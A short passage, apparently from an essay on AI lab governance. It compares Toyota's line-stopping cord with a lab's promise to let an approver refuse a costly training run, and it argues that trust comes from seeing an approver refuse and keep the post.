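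Workers at Toyota also pull the cord routinely, and stopping the line delays production by minutes. A refused training run might cost a lab hundreds of millions of dollars, so its leaders would be under far more pressure to find a way around the promise. Employees would learn more from seeing one approver refuse a chief executive's request and still hold the post a year later than from reading the promise.
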